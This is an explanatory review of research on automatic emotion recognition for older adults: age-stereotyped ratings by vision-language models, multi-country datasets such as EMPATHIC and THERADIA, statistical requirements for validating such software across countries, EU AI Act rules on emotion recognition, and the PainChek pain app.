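A developer who can't recruit older raters might ask a general-purpose AI model to answer as one. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well this works. The study used OASIS, a collection of 900 pictures of people, scenes, objects and animals, for which 822 Americans aged 18 to 74 had rated how pleasant or how exciting each picture was. Seventeen models that accept images and text, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each rated every picture four times, once with no age in the prompt and once each as a young, a middle-aged and an older adult.

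When the prompt gave no age, the models' pleasantness ratings closely followed the human averages, with a median correlation of 0.89. When they answered as an older adult, 16 of the 17 models gave lower average ratings than when they answered as a young adult. The real older raters gave slightly higher ratings than the young ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The table shows the differences on the seven-point pleasantness scale. The sensitive pictures are those the collection marks as sensitive.

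| Pictures | Number | Models, older minus young | People, 60 and over minus young |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Sensitive and unpleasant, such as violence or injury | 113 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Sensitive and pleasant, mostly nudity and erotic scenes | 54 | −0.85 | +0.44 |

On the unpleasant sensitive pictures, the models' ratings and people's ratings shifted with age in the same direction and by similar amounts. On the pleasant ones, all 17 models gave lower ratings when they answered as an older adult, while real older people gave higher ratings than young people did. Those 54 pictures make up 6% of the collection but account for about half of the models' average drop. The models' lower ratings seem to reflect an assumption that older people dislike erotic pictures.

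The models' descriptions of the pictures also changed. Words about memory appeared in 32% of the descriptions written as an older adult, compared with 4% of those written as a young one. Words about vulnerability rose from 11% to 21%, and words about excitement fell from 16% to 6%. Sadness gained more than any other label. When the researchers replaced the age with "retired", the ratings shifted in much the same way, which suggests that the models were drawing on a stereotype of later life.

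The human data in the comparison are weak. Only 25 people aged 60 or over rated pleasantness, so the +0.44 could plausibly be anything from 0.10 to 0.86. None was older than 74, and all took part online, which leaves out most people in care homes. The study also asked people how pictures made them feel, not what emotion they saw in someone's face, so it doesn't show how the same models would label an older person's expression.

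Ridoy and colleagues then tried to improve the ratings of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, on 300 of the pictures. Telling it to avoid age stereotypes, or having it criticise and revise its own answers, didn't help. It got the direction of the age difference right for 42% of the pictures, compared with 51% for the 17 models without such instructions. Showing it how people of different ages had rated similar pictures raised the figure to between 80% and 90%. On the other 600 pictures, the best of these methods was right for 85%, but a simple rule based only on how pleasant people in general found a picture was right for 94%.

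Describing an older adult in the prompt also made the models worse at predicting older people's ratings. Across the 17 models, the median error for raters aged 60 and over rose from 0.76 to 0.79 points, and from 0.75 to 1.21 on the pleasant sensitive pictures. A developer using such a model to stand in for older raters would have got closer to their answers by leaving age out of the prompt.

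## Older people in conversation with a machine

Companion robots and virtual coaches mostly have to recognize emotion while people are talking, when expressions are fainter than in posed photographs and speech also moves the face. According to Palmero and colleagues, people also show less emotion to a machine than to another person, so neutral moments greatly outnumber the rest, leaving few examples of other emotions for training software.

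Software can also mistake thinking about an answer for an emotion. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), older people talked to a robot and to a human partner while software classified their faces. At the start, the software detected "happy" in 21 cases with the robot and 22 with the person, so these participants smiled about as readily at the robot as at the person. It also reported negative emotions, based on brow movements that the researchers think were mainly signs of concentration.

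### The EMPATHIC recordings

The virtual coach came from EMPATHIC, a European project to help healthy older people stay independent. The software in the study by Palmero and colleagues (2023) is now outdated, but the study is still the closest example to follow for work across several countries. Native speakers in each country labelled the recordings, and the researchers trained the same kind of system on each country's recordings and on all three sets together.

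The collection includes 153 of the 157 people recorded. All were over 65 or turning 65 in 2019, lived independently and had good sight and hearing. Each person sat alone at a computer and had two conversations of five to ten minutes with the coach. The first was an introduction and the second was about eating habits. The participants believed the coach worked by itself.

The researchers started from 27 emotion categories, removed those they did not expect in such conversations and added others. They chose the terms in Spanish, French and Norwegian at the same time. Nine raters, three per country, labelled the voice, and six others, two per country, labelled the face from silent video. The face raters first watched up to a minute of each person to learn their usual expression. When raters disagreed too much, they discussed the recordings and labelled them again, which probably raised their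 final agreement.

The table shows the number of voice segments with each label. The kappa values show how far pairs of raters agreed.

| | Spain | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 44 | 31 |
| Average age | 69.5 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Calm | 38,359 | 19,875 | 13,960 |
| Pleased | 833 | 445 | 474 |
| Puzzled | 1,022 | 453 | 44 |
| Sad | 151 | 1 | 0 |
| Tense | 81 | 11 | 0 |
| Kappa, voice | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
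| Kappa, face | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Nearly all the labelled speech is calm. Because segments start one second apart, the 152 sad ones come from only about two and a half minutes of speech. The raters for the face labelled none of the roughly 3.7 million video frames as sad. The researchers therefore kept only three categories for the voice (calm, pleased and puzzled) and three for the face (neutral, happy and pensive). A system trained on these categories cannot report sadness, so its scores are no evidence that software can detect low mood.

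The best system had an unweighted average recall of 68% on the voice labels, compared with 33% for guessing. On the face labels, the best scores were about 73% while people were speaking and 75% while they were silent. The researchers tested each system only on people it had not trained on.

In use, only about one in ten of the best system's "pleased" and "puzzled" labels would be right. Of every 1,000 voice segments in the test data, about 959 are calm, 21 pleased and 20 puzzled. Given its recall for each emotion, the system would wrongly label about 233 of the calm segments as pleased or puzzled and correctly identify about 27 of the other 41.

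A system that used only the face scored almost as well while people spoke (68.0%) as while they were silent (68.5%). Its network was trained on both kinds of video, and one trained only on silent faces might do much worse.

### Training on one country or on all three

Palmero and colleagues then compared systems trained on one country's recordings with systems trained on all three countries' recordings. The first two rows of the table use the voice labels and the last two the face labels, for moments when people were speaking. Each cell gives the score after training on that country alone, then after pooled training.

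| Labels and inputs | Spain | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice labels, voice only | 64.2% → 66.2% | 66.3% → 63.7% | 63.1% → 66.6% |
| Voice labels, voice and face | 66.0% → 67.3% | 65.1% → 63.4% | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| Face labels, face only | 64.1% → 65.1% | 59.8% → 64.7% | 60.3% → 66.1% |
| Face labels, all inputs | 69.3% → 70.8% | 62.8% → 68.7% | 68.5% → 74.2% |

Pooling helped everywhere except in the French voice-only system, where the score fell by 2.6 points. That drop could be due to chance. The two French scores have standard errors of 1.2 and 1.5 points, but these appear to treat three runs on the same test people as independent. Counting the runs as one would raise the errors to about 2.1 and 2.6 points. The drop also comes mostly from the pleased category, where recall fell from 64% to 54%, while recall for calm rose from 72% to 77%. The French test data contain only 316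 pleased segments, or about five minutes of speech.

The Norwegian voice scores are inflated because Norway had only 29 usable puzzled segments, and some test groups contained none. For those groups, the researchers averaged only the categories that were present. For the voice-and-face system, the plain mean of the three recalls is about 59% before pooling and 62% after it, instead of 67% and 70%.

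If the French drop is real, it could come from the amount of data, the labelling or the way French participants spoke.

The amount of data explains the results for faces fairly well. Spain had the most recordings and gained least from pooling, while France and Norway each gained about 6 points with all inputs. The amount doesn't explain the result for French voices, because Norway had fewer people than France and still gained. The mix of data may matter more, since about three-quarters of the pleased segments in the pooled set are Spanish or Norwegian and the researchers did not balance the countries. If pleased French speakers sound different, the pooled system would have learned mainly from speakers who don't sound like them.

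There are also good reasons to doubt the labels. The French raters agreed least about the voice, and they marked about 30% of segments as slightly excited, compared with 3% to 4% in Spain and Norway. Face raters practised on shared videos from all three countries to agree on how strong an expression had to be, but voice raters did not, so the same voice label may stand for a different strength of emotion in each country.

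Other evidence suggests that the French participants did express themselves differently. The face raters, who were different people, also saw more emotion in France, labelling 4.7% of the French video of people speaking as happy, compared with 2.7% in Norway and 0.8% in Spain. Palmero and colleagues also found that the French voice features were slightly more spread out, and they suggest that some sounds of emotion are specific to a language or culture. Facial expressions also carried over between countries better than voices did, which fits this idea.

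The study can't separate the last two explanations, because French raters labelled only French people.

### Ready-made software on Spanish speakers

López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, tested existing software on the 78 Spanish participants without retraining it on them, which is closer to how a care provider would use a purchased product. They used facial expression networks trained on AffectNet, a smile detector, and a program that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative and was trained on Spanish social media posts.

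The facial expression software mostly agreed with the human raters about happy faces, but it often labelled neutral faces as sad. "Pensive" was not among its eight categories, and it classified most pensive faces as sad or neutral. It could therefore record an older person as sad when they pause to think before answering.

Wang, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues, found the same confusion between neutral and sad in networks trained on AffectNet, but both studies used the same 57 older people from FACES. The Spanish result extends the finding to a different group and to natural conversation. It doesn't show how much of the error comes from age, because the study had no younger group for comparison.

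People were barely more likely to be saying something positive when they smiled. Human raters judged their words positive in 34.0% of smiling moments and 33.3% of the others. López Camuñas and colleagues suggest that many smiles were polite or showed attention. Errors by the smile detector, which was right for 77% of clips in its own test, could also have weakened the link.

Accuracy also varied greatly between people. When the software judged the sentiment of a person's words, it agreed with human raters on 25% to 80% of statements, and for most people on 40% to 70%. For a few people, it therefore did no better than random guessing. Some participants' smile scores were typically between 0.8 and 1.0, while others' stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers counted a smile only when the score was above 0.85, a threshold they had chosen to avoid confusing smiles with speech. That threshold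 would miss nearly every smile of someone in the lower range.

López Camuñas and colleagues also interviewed 16 older people, with an average age of 77.3, in person about topics such as food, music and books. The software found more negative statements in these interviews than in the conversations with the coach. When it classified a face as sad, it classified the accompanying words as negative 28% of the time, compared with less than 10% with the coach. People may speak more openly to a person than to a machine, but the interviewees and topics also differed. Nobody has labelled the interviews by hand yet, so the software's accuracy on them is unknown.

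### Reactions to videos and other prompts

Other researchers prompt emotions instead of waiting for them to appear in conversation. *ElderReact* (2019), an early example, has more than 1,000 clips of older English speakers reacting to things they were shown. The clips total about two hours and show 46 people by one count and 40 by another. According to Palmero and colleagues, *ElderReact* found that systems trained on other age groups did worse on older people. The speakers may have exaggerated for the camera, so their emotions are probably easier to recognize than those in ordinary conversation. *ERIT Lightweight Multimodal Dataset for Elderly Emotion Recognition and Multimodal Fusion Evaluation* (2024) reuses ElderReact as still images and transcripts so that researchers can test general-purpose models such as GPT-4o on both together.

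*MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the first collection described in this section to record what people felt. The researchers showed videos to 42 Chinese adults aged 57 to 85, recorded their faces, brain activity and heartbeat, and had them rate their own emotions straight afterwards. They classed fifteen participants as having mild cognitive impairment because of low scores on a short cognitive test. They included heart and brain signals because people with this condition often show little on their faces even when their bodies react.

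The participants agreed fairly well about how pleasant a video was, but much less about how exciting it was. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement ranged across sessions from 0.62 to 0.70 for pleasantness and from 0.17 to 0.43 for excitement. A label based on what a video was meant to evoke would therefore often be wrong about how excited a viewer felt. Such data is also hard to collect. The researchers recruited 102 people, but only 42 had complete recordings because of technical faults and missed sessions.

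### Older and young adults on the same task

The French THERADIA recordings allow a direct comparison of age groups. Fournier and colleagues first recorded 52 healthy older adults (average age 67.9) and nine people with mild cognitive impairment. The participants did memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant controlled by a hidden person. To provoke emotions in some of the healthy participants, the researchers described exercises as easier or harder than they were, or gave critical or congratulatory feedback. For their 2026 comparison, they repeated the procedure with 52 young adults (average age 21.2).

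The researchers kept mainly clips that showed some emotion, so these scores do not measure how well a system would work during hours of neutral conversation. Raters labelled 2,735 clips of older people and 1,496 of young people, marking which of 23 emotion labels applied and rating each clip on five appraisal dimensions (novelty, pleasantness, goal conduciveness, coping and arousal). The comparison uses the five labels that passed the researchers' checks in both age groups: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised.

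The models used the face, the voice and an automatic transcript. The researchers use Bayes factors to report how strong the evidence is that the predictions beat chance by a meaningful margin. A factor of 7 means that the results are seven times as likely if the predictions beat chance by that margin as if they don't, and a factor below 3 is inconclusive.

| Training group | Test group | Emotion labels | Appraisal dimensions |
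|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Young | 7 for | over 1,000 for |
| Older | Older | over 100 for | over 1,000 for |
| Older | Young | 19 against | 57 for |
| Young | Older | 2 for (inconclusive) | 14 for |
| Both | Young | 2 for (inconclusive) | over 100 for |
| Both | Older | over 100 for | over 1,000 for |

Emotion labels lost their predictive power when models were trained on one age group and tested on the other, while appraisal dimensions remained predictive. The evidence that the labels fell to chance is good only for models trained on older people and tested on young ones. Care providers would more often use software trained on young people, and the result for labels in that case is inconclusive.

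Fournier and colleagues found strong evidence that changing the age group hurt labels and appraisal dimensions by about the same amount. Dimensions remained useful because they started with higher scores. For example, if labels scored 0.25 within an age group and dimensions 0.40, and both lost 0.15 across ages, labels would drop to 0.10, which the researchers treat as no better than chance, while dimensions would still score 0.25. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which says that appraisal dimensions generalise better.

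That advantage may come partly from raters agreeing more about the dimensions. For the older people, the correlation between two raters was about 0.7 for coping, goal conduciveness and pleasantness, but only between 0.11 and 0.26 for the intensity of the five emotion labels. A model can't consistently predict labels that raters assign inconsistently. Being easier to rate would still be a good reason to use the dimensions.

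In THERADIA, training on both age groups worked no better than training on the tested group alone. Adding younger people's data had helped in other experiments, such as the one with older English speakers in BiMotion. The results may differ because the English training data for older people came from very few voices, while THERADIA already had 61 older participants.

#### Why older people were easier to predict

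Models predicted the older adults' states better than the young adults', whichever training data and type of label the researchers used. This is the opposite of the age gap on photographs. The difference was especially large when the models used only measurements of facial movements. Their average concordance with the raters on the five dimensions was then 0.29 for older people and 0.02 for young people. These figures come from different splits of the data into training and test groups, so the comparison is rough.

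Fournier and colleagues suggest that the older participants showed a wider range of emotions because they were more engaged. In questionnaires, the older participants reported more interest in the task, less fatigue and less desire to give up. The researchers also suggest that young people's expressions vary more. But the older group also had nearly twice as many labelled clips, which gave the models more training data, and raters agreed more about older people's coping, pleasantness and goal conduciveness. Rater agreement can't explain the whole difference, because raters agreed slightly more about the young people on the five emotion labels.

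The people who labelled the clips may matter as well. Six French students labelled the older people's recordings, and six students labelled the young people's. In both cases the students were studying engineering, business or biology, but it is unclear from the papers whether they were the same six. They were probably close in age to the young participants and decades younger than the older ones.

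The high scores for older people show that a model can predict how students judge their emotions. If students regularly mistake an older person's resting face for frustration, a model can learn the same mistake and still score well. A test with older raters, or with the participants' own reports of what they felt, would show how much this inflates the results.

### When combining face, voice and words helps

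Combining inputs usually improves accuracy, but the gain depends on whether the added input contains information the first lacks. In the EMPATHIC study, Palmero and colleagues compared the voice, the face, and measurements of gaze and head movement. The table shows scores after training on data from all three countries. The face labels are for moments when people were speaking.

| Input | Voice labels | Face labels |
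|---|---|---|
| Voice | 66.6% | 56.4% |
| Face | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| Gaze and head | 39.9% | 57.3% |
| Voice and face | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Voice, gaze and head | 65.8% | – |
| Face, gaze and head | – | 71.6% |
| All three | 68.2% | 72.7% |

Adding the face to the voice raised the score by 1.7 points, while adding gaze and head movements to the voice lowered it slightly. For the face labels, gaze and head movements were the most useful addition because they identified people who were thinking. Alone, they detected 74% of pensive moments, compared with 58% for the face. The face network analysed one frame at a time, so it could not detect someone looking away and back. In a care home, tracking gaze might stop software from labelling thoughtful people as sad.

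Extra inputs can also make a system worse when there is little training data. When the network was trained only on French recordings, its score on French voice labels fell from 66.3% with the voice alone to 65.1% with the face added and 63.5% with all three inputs. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning the network learned details of the training recordings that did not apply to new people.

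Combining inputs brought larger gains in the THERADIA recordings of older people. Fournier and colleagues used the concordance correlation coefficient to measure how closely the predictions matched the raters' judgments. The table shows results for learned features.

| State | Words | Voice | Face | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Frustrated | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
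| Interested | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Annoyed | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Coping | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Goal conduciveness | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Pleasantness | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Arousal | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The face was the best single input for predicting happiness, the voice for frustration and the words for interest. Combining them helped most with coping and goal conduciveness, where all three inputs did fairly well alone and seemed to capture different things. It made predictions of interest and annoyance slightly worse and made no difference for arousal. The combination beat each input alone on seven of the ten labels the researchers tested. These results come from one test group of 13 people, so small differences mean little.

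Differences in what the raters saw and heard probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. THERADIA's raters watched the video with sound and considered the words, voice, face and body, so each input contained some of the information behind their ratings. EMPATHIC's raters either listened or watched, so adding the face to a system scored on voice labels could help only where the face happened to match what listeners heard. A buyer who sees a large gain from combining inputs should therefore ask what the raters saw and heard.

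A system that labels face and voice separately can keep working if one input fails or a resident turns it off. In the EMPATHIC study, a system using only the voice scored 56% on the face labels, compared with 68% for one using the face. With the camera off, a voice system could still pick out some happy and pensive moments while a person was speaking, but it would have nothing to analyse while they were silent.

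## What validation across several countries would need to show

Most evidence on older people comes from small groups, single countries or posed photographs. A care provider choosing a product needs evidence for a claim that specifies the software version, the people and places it is for, and how often it may be wrong. One such claim would be "In each of Spain, France and Norway, version 3 finds at least 80% of care home residents over 75 who are distressed, and raises a false alert for at most 10% of those who aren't." The claim is false if the software misses either target in any of the three countries. The EMPATHIC study came closest to testing such a claim, with 153 older people in those countries, but it had no younger group and its final categories left out sadness.

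### What an alert would be worth

Software that met this target would still raise mostly false alerts. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks, and the resident is distressed in 50 of them (5%). With a sensitivity (recall for distress) of 80%, it would detect 40 of the 50. Specificity is the share of checks without distress that correctly raise no alert. At 90%, the software would raise 95 false alerts in the other 950 checks, so 40 of its 135 alerts would be correct.

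| Calm residents misread as distressed | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 15% | 40 | 143 | 22% |
| 62% | 40 | 589 | 6% |

The last row uses the rate at which Wang's AffectNet models misread older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. Those faces were posed, so the rate in a care home could be higher or lower. For half of its alerts to be right, the software could misread only about 4% of calm residents.

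The share of correct alerts also depends on how common distress is. If 20% of residents were distressed, 67% of alerts in the first row would be correct instead of 30%. In a trial that recruited equal numbers of distressed and calm people, 89% would be correct with the same software. Suppliers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each country, so that a care home can work out the share of correct alerts for its own residents.

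These figures also help in deciding how much less accurate a system can acceptably be for older people. A drop in specificity from 90% to 85% lowers the share of alerts that are correct from 30% to 22%. That might be tolerable in a robot that uses the reading to choose a topic of conversation, but not in one that uses it to call a nurse.

### Whom to record

Each country needs a younger group as well as an older one, to show how much of the error is related to age. Suppose a system is right for 70% of older people in one country and 68% in another. If it is right for 75% of younger people in the first country and 85% in the second, the first country's problem is mostly with the language, the culture or the recordings, and the second's is mostly with age.

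The older group should match the people who will use the product. The people in the FACES and EMPATHIC collections don't represent care home residents in their late eighties. Researchers also need to record hearing aids, dentures, dementia, depression and Parkinson's disease. Herron and colleagues give an example from speech recognition. If 1 in 20 of the men in a data set has Parkinson's disease but only 1 in 100 of the women, the software may seem to work worse for men when the disease explains the difference. A study across countries could similarly mistake a difference in health for a difference between countries if one team recruited through a memory clinic and another through a social club.

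Equipment can cause similar errors. Lin and colleagues report that the compression used in telephone calls degrades women's speech more than men's. If the Spanish team recorded over the telephone and the Norwegian team used a studio microphone, nobody could separate the effect of the country from the effect of the telephone line. All teams should use the same cameras, microphones and room layout, then repeat some recordings with the equipment care homes have.

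The data need to record country, language and accent separately. A data set that records only "Germany" would put people speaking Turkish, Bavarian German and Turkish-accented German in one group. Researchers could record each person's first language, the language they speak in the clip, the age at which they learned it, and any regional dialect.

The test material should include both posed and spontaneous expressions. Posed ones show whether the software can recognise the same requested expression in every country, and make results easier to compare with older studies. Spontaneous ones show how the software would perform in use. The spontaneous material should include many hours of ordinary calm conversation and silence, because nearly all the false alerts would come from those.

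Herron and colleagues suggest checking speech recordings by comparing accuracy between middle-aged groups. Adults' voices change little in middle age, so if a system is clearly more accurate for one of these groups than for another, the groups probably differ in something other than age. The check doesn't work for faces, because accuracy on photographs already falls between young adulthood and middle age.

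### Who supplies the correct answer

Raters in each country should label their own country's clips and a shared sample from the others, which the EMPATHIC voice raters did not do. If Spanish and French raters disagree about the same clips, the difference comes from the labelling. If they agree that one country's speakers sound more excited, the difference probably comes from the speakers.

Each country's raters should include younger and older adults, since the age groups judge the intensity of expressions differently. All raters should see and hear the same material without knowing the software's output. The project also needs to check its translations of the emotion words, because a mistranslated label would look like a cultural difference.

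The people in the recordings should say what they felt, ideally straight after each clip, and the researchers should score the software against both the self-reports and the observers' labels. A product that claims to detect distress should do well against the self-reports, while one that only claims to recognise how a person comes across could rely on the observers' labels.

Many people with advanced dementia can't give a reliable self-report. For them, researchers could combine ratings from someone who knows the person well with recordings of events likely to cause distress or pleasure, such as a painful transfer from bed to chair or a visit from a relative. This evidence is weaker than self-reports, so researchers should report the results for this group separately.

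### Leaving one country out of training

A system trained and tested on the same countries may do worse in a new one. To measure this, researchers train it on every country except one, test it on the country they left out, and repeat this for each country. They have to set the alert threshold without the left-out country's recordings, because a supplier entering a new market wouldn't have them.

They can then compare each result with that of a system trained on data that includes the country, tested on people who were not in the training data. If a system scores 72% on Norwegians after training on data from Spain and France, and 78% after training on data from all three countries, launching in Norway without local data lowers its score by 6 points.

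A test in three countries gives only three country-level results. If all three countries are in Western Europe, the results provide little evidence about accuracy in Japan or Ethiopia. Adding a fourth, very different country would provide more evidence about how accuracy varies between countries than recording more people in the first three.

### Whether a score means the same everywhere

Even when software does quite well in each country, a score of 6 for sadness may describe different states in different people. Statisticians call the property that rules this out measurement invariance: people in the same state get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. For a system that rates an emotion on a scale, a simple model is

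score = a + b × state + random error

Here a is the score for a person who has none of the emotion, and b is how much the score rises for each step in the emotion's strength. Both can differ between groups. In this invented example, the software raises an alert at a score of 6.

| Group | a | b | Strength of emotion at which the alert starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people, country A | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
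| Older people, country A | 4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Older people, country B | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |

The older people in country A start with a higher sadness score, perhaps because of folds around the mouth, so mild sadness triggers an alert. In country B, the score rises more slowly as sadness increases, perhaps because people there show less of what they feel. An older person in country B has to be twice as sad as a younger person in country A before the system alerts staff.

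If the slope b is the same in two groups (metric invariance), a one-point change in score means the same in both, and staff can compare changes over time between the groups. If the intercept a is also the same (scalar invariance), they can compare score levels too. The software can use one alert threshold for all groups only if both a and b are equal. A personal baseline corrects for differences in a but not in b.

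To test for invariance, researchers need several measures of the same state, such as a self-report, a local observer's rating and the software's score. They fit one model that lets a and b differ between groups and another that forces them to be equal. If the second model fits the data clearly worse, the scores are not comparable. For software that outputs emotion names, researchers can instead compare error rates between groups, such as the share of people who said they were calm but whom the software labelled sad.

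The test depends on the other measures being comparable across countries. American and Japanese raters differ in how intense they rate the same facial expression, so observers' ratings may not be comparable either. The shared clips that raters in every country label help, since they show how much ratings differ between countries. Invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a program that rated everyone 3 would pass all of these checks.

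### Results for each group, and calibration

A report should give results for every combination of country and age group, and for each emotion within each combination, because an overall figure can hide a failure in one group.

Dividing the data further by sex or accent soon leaves very few people in each group. Herron and colleagues point out that finer groups reveal more specific errors, but that a result for five people may reflect only those five. The researchers can decide before the study which groups have to reach the target and recruit enough people for those. They can still publish the smaller groups' results, with intervals that show how uncertain they are.

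Calibration also needs checking in each group, because it can worsen with age. A small group of older people can appear worse calibrated than a large group of younger people even when there is no real difference. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated and is right for 80% of the labels in one confidence bin. With 36 labels in the bin, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 5 percentage points by chance. With 360 labels, it will typically differ by less than 2. Comparing random samples of equal size from each group avoids this problem.

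### Counting people instead of clips

Clips of the same person resemble one another, so a thousand clips from ten residents provide much less evidence than one clip from each of a thousand residents. In the study's retraining experiment, the same 57 or so people in an age group reappeared across 20 random divisions into training and test sets. To show how much this matters, Wang simulated data with no true effect and applied a standard test that treated the 20 divisions as independent. The test gave a false positive in 25% of the simulated data sets, when the rate should have been about 5%. Averaging the results for each person before testing reduced the rate to 3%.

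Averages can be misleading in the same way. Suppose one resident supplies 910 clips and nine others supply 10 each. If the software is right for 90% of the first resident's clips and 50% of everyone else's, its accuracy over all 1,000 clips is 86%. Its average accuracy per person is 54%, which is a better guide to how accurate it would be for the next resident. Herron and colleagues recommend calculating each speaker's score and then averaging those scores.

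They also suggest that researchers may leave out speakers with extreme scores when a group is small, so that one unusual voice doesn't distort the result. In care, this would be a mistake, because the software may nearly always fail for a resident with slurred speech or little facial expression, and a buyer needs to know that such people exist. A report could give the share of people for whom accuracy falls below a set level, such as 60%, alongside the average.

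### How many people a study needs

Failing to find a significant age gap doesn't prove that there isn't one, as the Danish study with 12 people per group illustrates. To show that a system is acceptable, researchers must choose the largest loss of accuracy for older people that they would tolerate, called the margin, and demonstrate that the true loss is smaller. With a margin of 5 points, the whole 95% interval for the loss has to lie below 5 points. Wang's intervals extended about 4 points either side of the estimate, so a system tested on the FACES photographs would pass only if its observed loss was smaller than about 1 point.

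The usual formula for the number of independent observations in each group is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies for younger and older people, and d is the margin. The values of z_α and z_β are 1.96 and 0.84, as before, which gives an 80% chance of passing when the groups are truly equal. If both groups are truly at 80%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 1,004

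That would be enough if every clip came from a different person. If each person supplies m clips and the correlation between results for the same person is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many clips. With 12 clips each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 4.3 times as many, or about 4,317 clips from 360 people in each age group in each country.

With 50 clips each, the study would still need about 315 people, and with any number of clips it would need at least 301.

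The correlation matters much more. A correlation of 0.3 means the software's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The table shows how the number changes, again with 12 clips per person.

| Correlation within a person | Standard deviation of accuracy between people | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 points | 130 |
| 0.14 | 15 points | 213 |
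| 0.30 | 22 points | 360 |
| 0.50 | 28 points | 544 |

Before recruitment, a pilot study should estimate how strongly results from the same person are correlated. Wang's intervals are about as wide as they would be if each person's 12 photographs were independent, which suggests a correlation near zero. But everyone in FACES posed the same six expressions under the same lights. People probably differ much more in conversation, as tests of ready-made software on Spanish speakers suggest.

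All of these numbers are for a system with no age gap. If the system's true accuracy is 2 points lower for older people, it is still within the margin, but showing this takes about 1,035 people per group. A claim about three countries requires the system to pass a test in each one. With an 80% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing all three is 51%. Raising that to 80% takes about 540 people per group in each country, or roughly 3,200 people in total, about 20 times as many as took part in EMPATHIC. Widening the margin to 10 points would cut the number to 90 per group for a single country, but would mean accepting a much larger loss of accuracy for older people.

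Accuracy is hardest to validate for rare emotions. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 distressed people. If 5% of residents are distressed when the software checks them, researchers would have to screen about 4,900 residents in each country to find that many. They could instead recruit people whom staff already know to be distressed, but these are likely to be the more obvious cases, which the software might detect more easily.

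### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice. *Recital 44* of the Act explains why lawmakers restricted it. They doubted its scientific basis because the expression of emotions varies "considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". They also listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as its main shortcomings. A study across countries would measure similar properties.

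Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The recital gives the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and pupils, as the reason for the ban. A companion robot that reads only residents' faces is therefore probably outside the ban, but one that also reads carers' faces could be covered by it.

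Most other emotion recognition counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. Conversational AI companions are not automatically high-risk, but they may be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from the voice or a video call. Detecting a smile counts only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The guidelines are not final. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

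Suppliers don't yet have to meet the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. This was partly because the technical standards were late, so suppliers also lack an agreed method for showing that they comply.

Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A robot that a private care home buys in 2026 might never have to meet the requirements.

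The high-risk rules require suppliers to look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but they don't set a number of participants or a largest acceptable gap in accuracy between age groups. Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity or a diagnosis of dementia. The Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, so a care provider could also check the results for its own residents.

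The Act's definition of emotion excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so these particular rules do not cover a tool that assesses only pain.

### PainChek as an example

PainChek is a phone app that helps staff assess pain in people with dementia who can't describe it. It is one of the few products that read older people's faces and have evidence from several countries. The app scans the face for about three seconds and looks for nine movements linked to pain, such as lowered brows. A member of staff then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 counts as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 to 42 as severe.

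The app's reading of the face can add at most 9 points to the total score, so the software alone can never report moderate or severe pain. The published results are for the total score, so they measure how well the app and a trained member of staff work together, not how accurately the app reads faces in each country.

#### Two British studies

*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) compared the app, which had already been tested in Australia, with the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper checklist. A researcher and a nurse assessed 22 residents of one British care home at the same time, without seeing each other's scores. The two tools' scores had a correlation of 0.82.

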